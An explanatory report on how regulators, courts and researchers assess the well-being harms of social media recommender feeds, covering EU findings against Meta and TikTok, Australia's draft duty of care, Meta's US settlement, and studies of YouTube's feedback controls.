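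The European Commission reached similar conclusions about Meta in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) also criticises the tools meant to help people limit their time, because they are easy to dismiss, even the ones Meta switches on for teenagers, and do not meaningfully reduce use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

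The European Commission's November finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them.

TikTok called the first finding against it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the second "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that is about $11 billion.

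The findings on addictive design draw on the companies' risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts. This evidence is suitable for deciding whether a company ignored a risk or did too little about it. It doesn't provide an estimate of how much sleep teenagers lose because of autoplay, and the law doesn't require one. So parents couldn't tell from a confirmed breach how large the harm is, or whether turning off infinite scroll helps, since teenagers might scroll through another app instead. Meta could test whether it helps by turning off infinite scroll for a random half of users and measuring sleep in both groups.

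### Australia's draft duty of care

Australia bars under-16s from having accounts on many social media platforms. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can also require companies to report how they protect users, including from the risks of recommenders.

The eSafety Commissioner's May 2026 position paper, *Recommender Systems*, emphasises cumulative harm. Seeing a hundred videos about dieting in a week can be harmful even if each would be harmless alone. A platform may also recommend videos about relapse to someone who watches videos about recovering from an eating disorder. Some people in recovery find these helpful and others harmful, so moderators who judge each video on its own can't tell whether a feed is safe for a particular person. An evaluator would have to look at whole feeds and at who receives them. The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't measure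 these harms itself.

On 8 September 2026, the Australian government released a draft law to create a Digital Duty of Care. The planned duties, listed in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), include assessing, reducing and measuring risks. High-risk services would have to report publicly or to the regulator. Certain services would also be audited from time to time, whereas the EU requires an audit every year. Daniel Angus, an academic quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, says platforms should not be "marking their own homework", so he welcomes the draft's provisions for independent researchers to obtain data.

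The best-known proposal would give users a choice of feed. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms would have to ask all new and existing users whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed or only posts from accounts they follow. Companies would also have to document their safety measures and keep them effective. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million, which one academic considers far too small for companies of this size. In September the government was still consulting on the draft and promised to introduce a bill to Parliament before the end of the year.

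### Is a time-ordered feed a test of well-being?

A law that gives people the option of a feed chosen without their personal data can be worth having even if it doesn't make them happier, because some people don't want a company to use their data to choose what they see. But a regulator can confirm that the option exists without learning anything about well-being, so regulators may check for the option instead of measuring well-being.

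The alternatives also differ. The DSA option must not use profiling but doesn't have to be in time order, so TikTok's non-personalised feed can show videos chosen for their popularity locally and around the world. The Australian option would show posts from friends and creators the user has chosen, but it wouldn't protect the user from a friend who posts about extreme diets every day.

People's choices are also hard to interpret. Lisa Harrison, another of the academics quoted by the Science Media Centre, cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries in which only one in five would switch off personalised recommendations. She says that in Europe the alternative feeds are hard to find and people who try them drift back. The software causes some of this drift, although a company could present it as proof that users prefer its ranking. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to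 let Dutch users keep their choice of a non-profiled feed, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching them back.

Only random assignment gives a fair comparison. The earlier experiment that randomly assigned X users to the two feeds found no significant effect on life satisfaction but could not rule out a small one.

Australia's notification could provide a much larger test. Suppose a platform sends it to a random half of its users in January and to the rest in July. By June, 20% of the January group have switched to the time-ordered feed and nobody in the July group has. If average WHO-5 scores are 0.4 points higher in the January group, and the notification has no effect except through the feed, then switching raised the scores of those who switched by an average of 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 points.

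However, the 80% who didn't switch dilute the difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 2 points is 0.1 SD, and an ordinary experiment would need about 1,570 completed surveys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Here the difference between the groups is only 0.02 SD, so the platform would need about 39,200 in each. A national platform could survey that many people, but the draft would have to require it. Megan Lim of the Burnet Institute, a medical research organisation, says in the same collection of comments that a setting's existence doesn't show whether people understand it, use it or see less harmful content as a result.

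### Meta's settlement with US states

American states have taken companies to court instead. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement that ended early a federal trial over claims that features of Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a coalition of 51 attorneys general. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that the judge approved the main agreement the same day.

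Meta will pay over ten years and change its apps for Americans under 18. Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026) describes the main changes. Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and they will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will hide like counts, but teenagers will have to turn off autoplay or choose a time-ordered feed themselves, and hardly anyone changes such settings.

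The agreement's clearest measurement requirements concern age. Meta must meet goals for how often its software mistakes a minor for an adult, and outside auditors will regularly check how well the software works. If a million teenagers have accounts and the software wrongly classes 5% as adults, the limits won't apply to 50,000 of them, so this error rate affects every other protection.

For the new features, the Wisconsin Department of Justice says that an independent auditor and a committee of states will regularly assess both implementation and "efficacy". Implementation is fairly easy to check, for instance by seeing whether a 15-year-old's account locks at midnight. Efficacy could mean several things. Teenagers will certainly spend fewer late-night minutes on Instagram if it locks them out, but they may move to YouTube, and only a measure of their sleep would reveal that. Outsiders can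 judge the auditor's conclusions only if the methods and figures become public.

Arturo Bejar, who helped create Instagram's survey of bad experiences and was the first witness at the trial, told the Associated Press that the settlement is a "significant milestone". But he said it has a big problem because "it allows Meta to define harm". He compares the time limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. Suppose a girl watches three hours of videos a day and a tenth of them make her feel worse about her body. Limiting her to two hours cuts her exposure to these videos from 18 minutes a day to 12. That is an improvement, but a tenth of what she watches still has this effect. If Meta counts only videos that break its own rules, the remaining 12 minutes may not count as harm.

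Bejar is more positive about the age checks because they have "measurement", "independent testing" and "goals". The states could treat recommendations the same way, by asking teenagers about their experiences in a survey that Meta doesn't control and setting a target for the results.

The settlement also makes it hard to learn which changes help. If American teenagers sleep more in 2027, the reason could be the night-time block, the daily limit, or something unrelated to Meta. Introducing the features at different times in randomly chosen regions would help separate these possible causes.

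### Four ways to look in from outside

Researchers don't have to wait for a court or a regulator. Each of their usual methods records something different:

| Method | What it records | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | No real person is watching |
| Donated data | What real people watched, often over months or years | Volunteers may be unusual, and the company decides what the file contains |
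| Browser extension | What appears on a real person's screen | Usually misses phone apps |
| Independent survey | What people say happened to them and how they feel | Can't show what the recommender did |

For a 2023 report, Amnesty International and its partners set up automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts that had watched mental health content were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the amount shown to accounts with no such interest. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, says the Commission's November finding closely resembles these results.

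Because the researchers control everything an account does, they can be fairly confident that the difference in viewing caused the difference in recommendations. But an account that lingers on every sad video is an extreme case, since a real teenager skips some of them, gets bored and searches for something else, such as football. Test accounts can therefore show that a rabbit hole exists, but not how many people fall into it or how they feel when they do.

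Donated data help with the first of these questions. Europeans have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can donate it to researchers. Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, collected 9.2 million recommendations from 347 users this way. They estimated that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos followed from interests the users had already shown. These files show what people saw, but not which videos TikTok considered and rejected, or what would have happened if the same people had been given a different feed.

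A browser extension can record a feed as the user sees it and can also change it, which lets researchers run experiments. Companies can make this research difficult. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used an extension to collect political adverts, saying the project had broken its rules on collecting data.

Of the four methods, only independent surveys such as the Neely index ask people directly how a platform affects them, but the answers alone can't separate the effects of the feed from those of messages, friends or life outside the app. The most useful studies therefore combine methods. For example, Milli and colleagues used an extension to capture people's Twitter feeds and a survey to learn what they thought of the posts.

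### Does YouTube's "Not interested" button work?

Platforms often answer complaints about recommendations by pointing to controls that let people reject what they don't want. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's controls with a browser extension. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky report on 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million recommended videos.

The extension added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Every volunteer saw the same button, but what it did depended on their randomly assigned group. For some, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike. For others, it sent "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing. A model trained on human judgements then estimated how often later recommendations resembled a video the volunteer had rejected.

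| Message sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still shown, for every 100 in the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the differences come from the kind of people who press each button. The study's weak point is how it defines an unwanted video. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. Someone who rejects a graphic video from a war may want no more war footage, or may only dislike that clip, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Still, many people who press "Not interested" will probably be surprised that it leaves 89 of every 100 similar videos in place.

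Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) got a very different result with test accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to get rid of them. The "Not interested" control worked best, removing 88% of homepage recommendations on that topic.

The two studies may both be right. The test accounts pressed the button again and again, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise watched as usual. The studies also measured different things, and YouTube may have changed its software between them. The button can probably work for someone very persistent but does little for most people. Liu and colleagues also found that 44% of the 300 American users they surveyed didn't know it existed. Mozilla's result is more relevant to judging YouTube's effect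 on the public because its volunteers used the site in their own way. Neither experiment shows whether anyone felt better for seeing fewer unwanted videos.

### What "Better Feeds" asks companies to disclose

Outsiders could avoid much of this investigation if companies published their own results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers and former platform staff to propose rules for publishing them in *Better Feeds* (2025).

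Regulators and outside researchers want companies to disclose the data and weights behind their rankings and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. The metrics may be more revealing. X's published weights show how much a reply currently counts relative to a like, but staff can change them next month. If a team's bonus depends on daily viewing time, outsiders can guess how the weights will change.

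*Better Feeds* also proposes holdout groups of users who don't receive design changes for a year or more. Companies would publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them, so regulators would not have to rely on leaks from employees.

But a company could meet this requirement by choosing measures that make it look good, or by surveying so few people that no harm would be statistically significant. A regulator could prevent both by choosing a few outcome questions, setting a minimum number of answers and applying the same rules to every large platform. This would also address the complaint that companies define risks differently.

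### A checklist for reading a well-being claim

Suppose Minnow announces that teenagers who use its new Calm Feed have 12% higher well-being. Five questions show how much the claim is worth:

| Question | What Minnow did | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which outcome? | Asked "How do you feel right now?" after a funny clip | WHO-5 scores and hours of sleep |
| Whose? | Counted the 3,000 teenagers who answered, out of 60,000 it asked | Separate results for teenagers who were already unhappy, and a follow-up of those who didn't answer or left |
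| Against what comparison? | Compared teenagers who turned on Calm Feed with those who didn't | Offer Calm Feed to a random half and compare everyone in both halves |
| For how long? | One week | Six months or more |
| Who chose the measure? | The product team, after looking at 20 questions | An outside panel, before the test, with every result published |

The choice of comparison can change the figure most. Suppose the 12% comes from Calm Feed users scoring 56 out of 100 and other users scoring 50. If the Calm Feed users had already scored 55 before they turned it on, and the others had stayed at 50, the gain is at most about 1 point, or 2%. Even that point may come from whatever else was happening the week a teenager decided to try something calmer.
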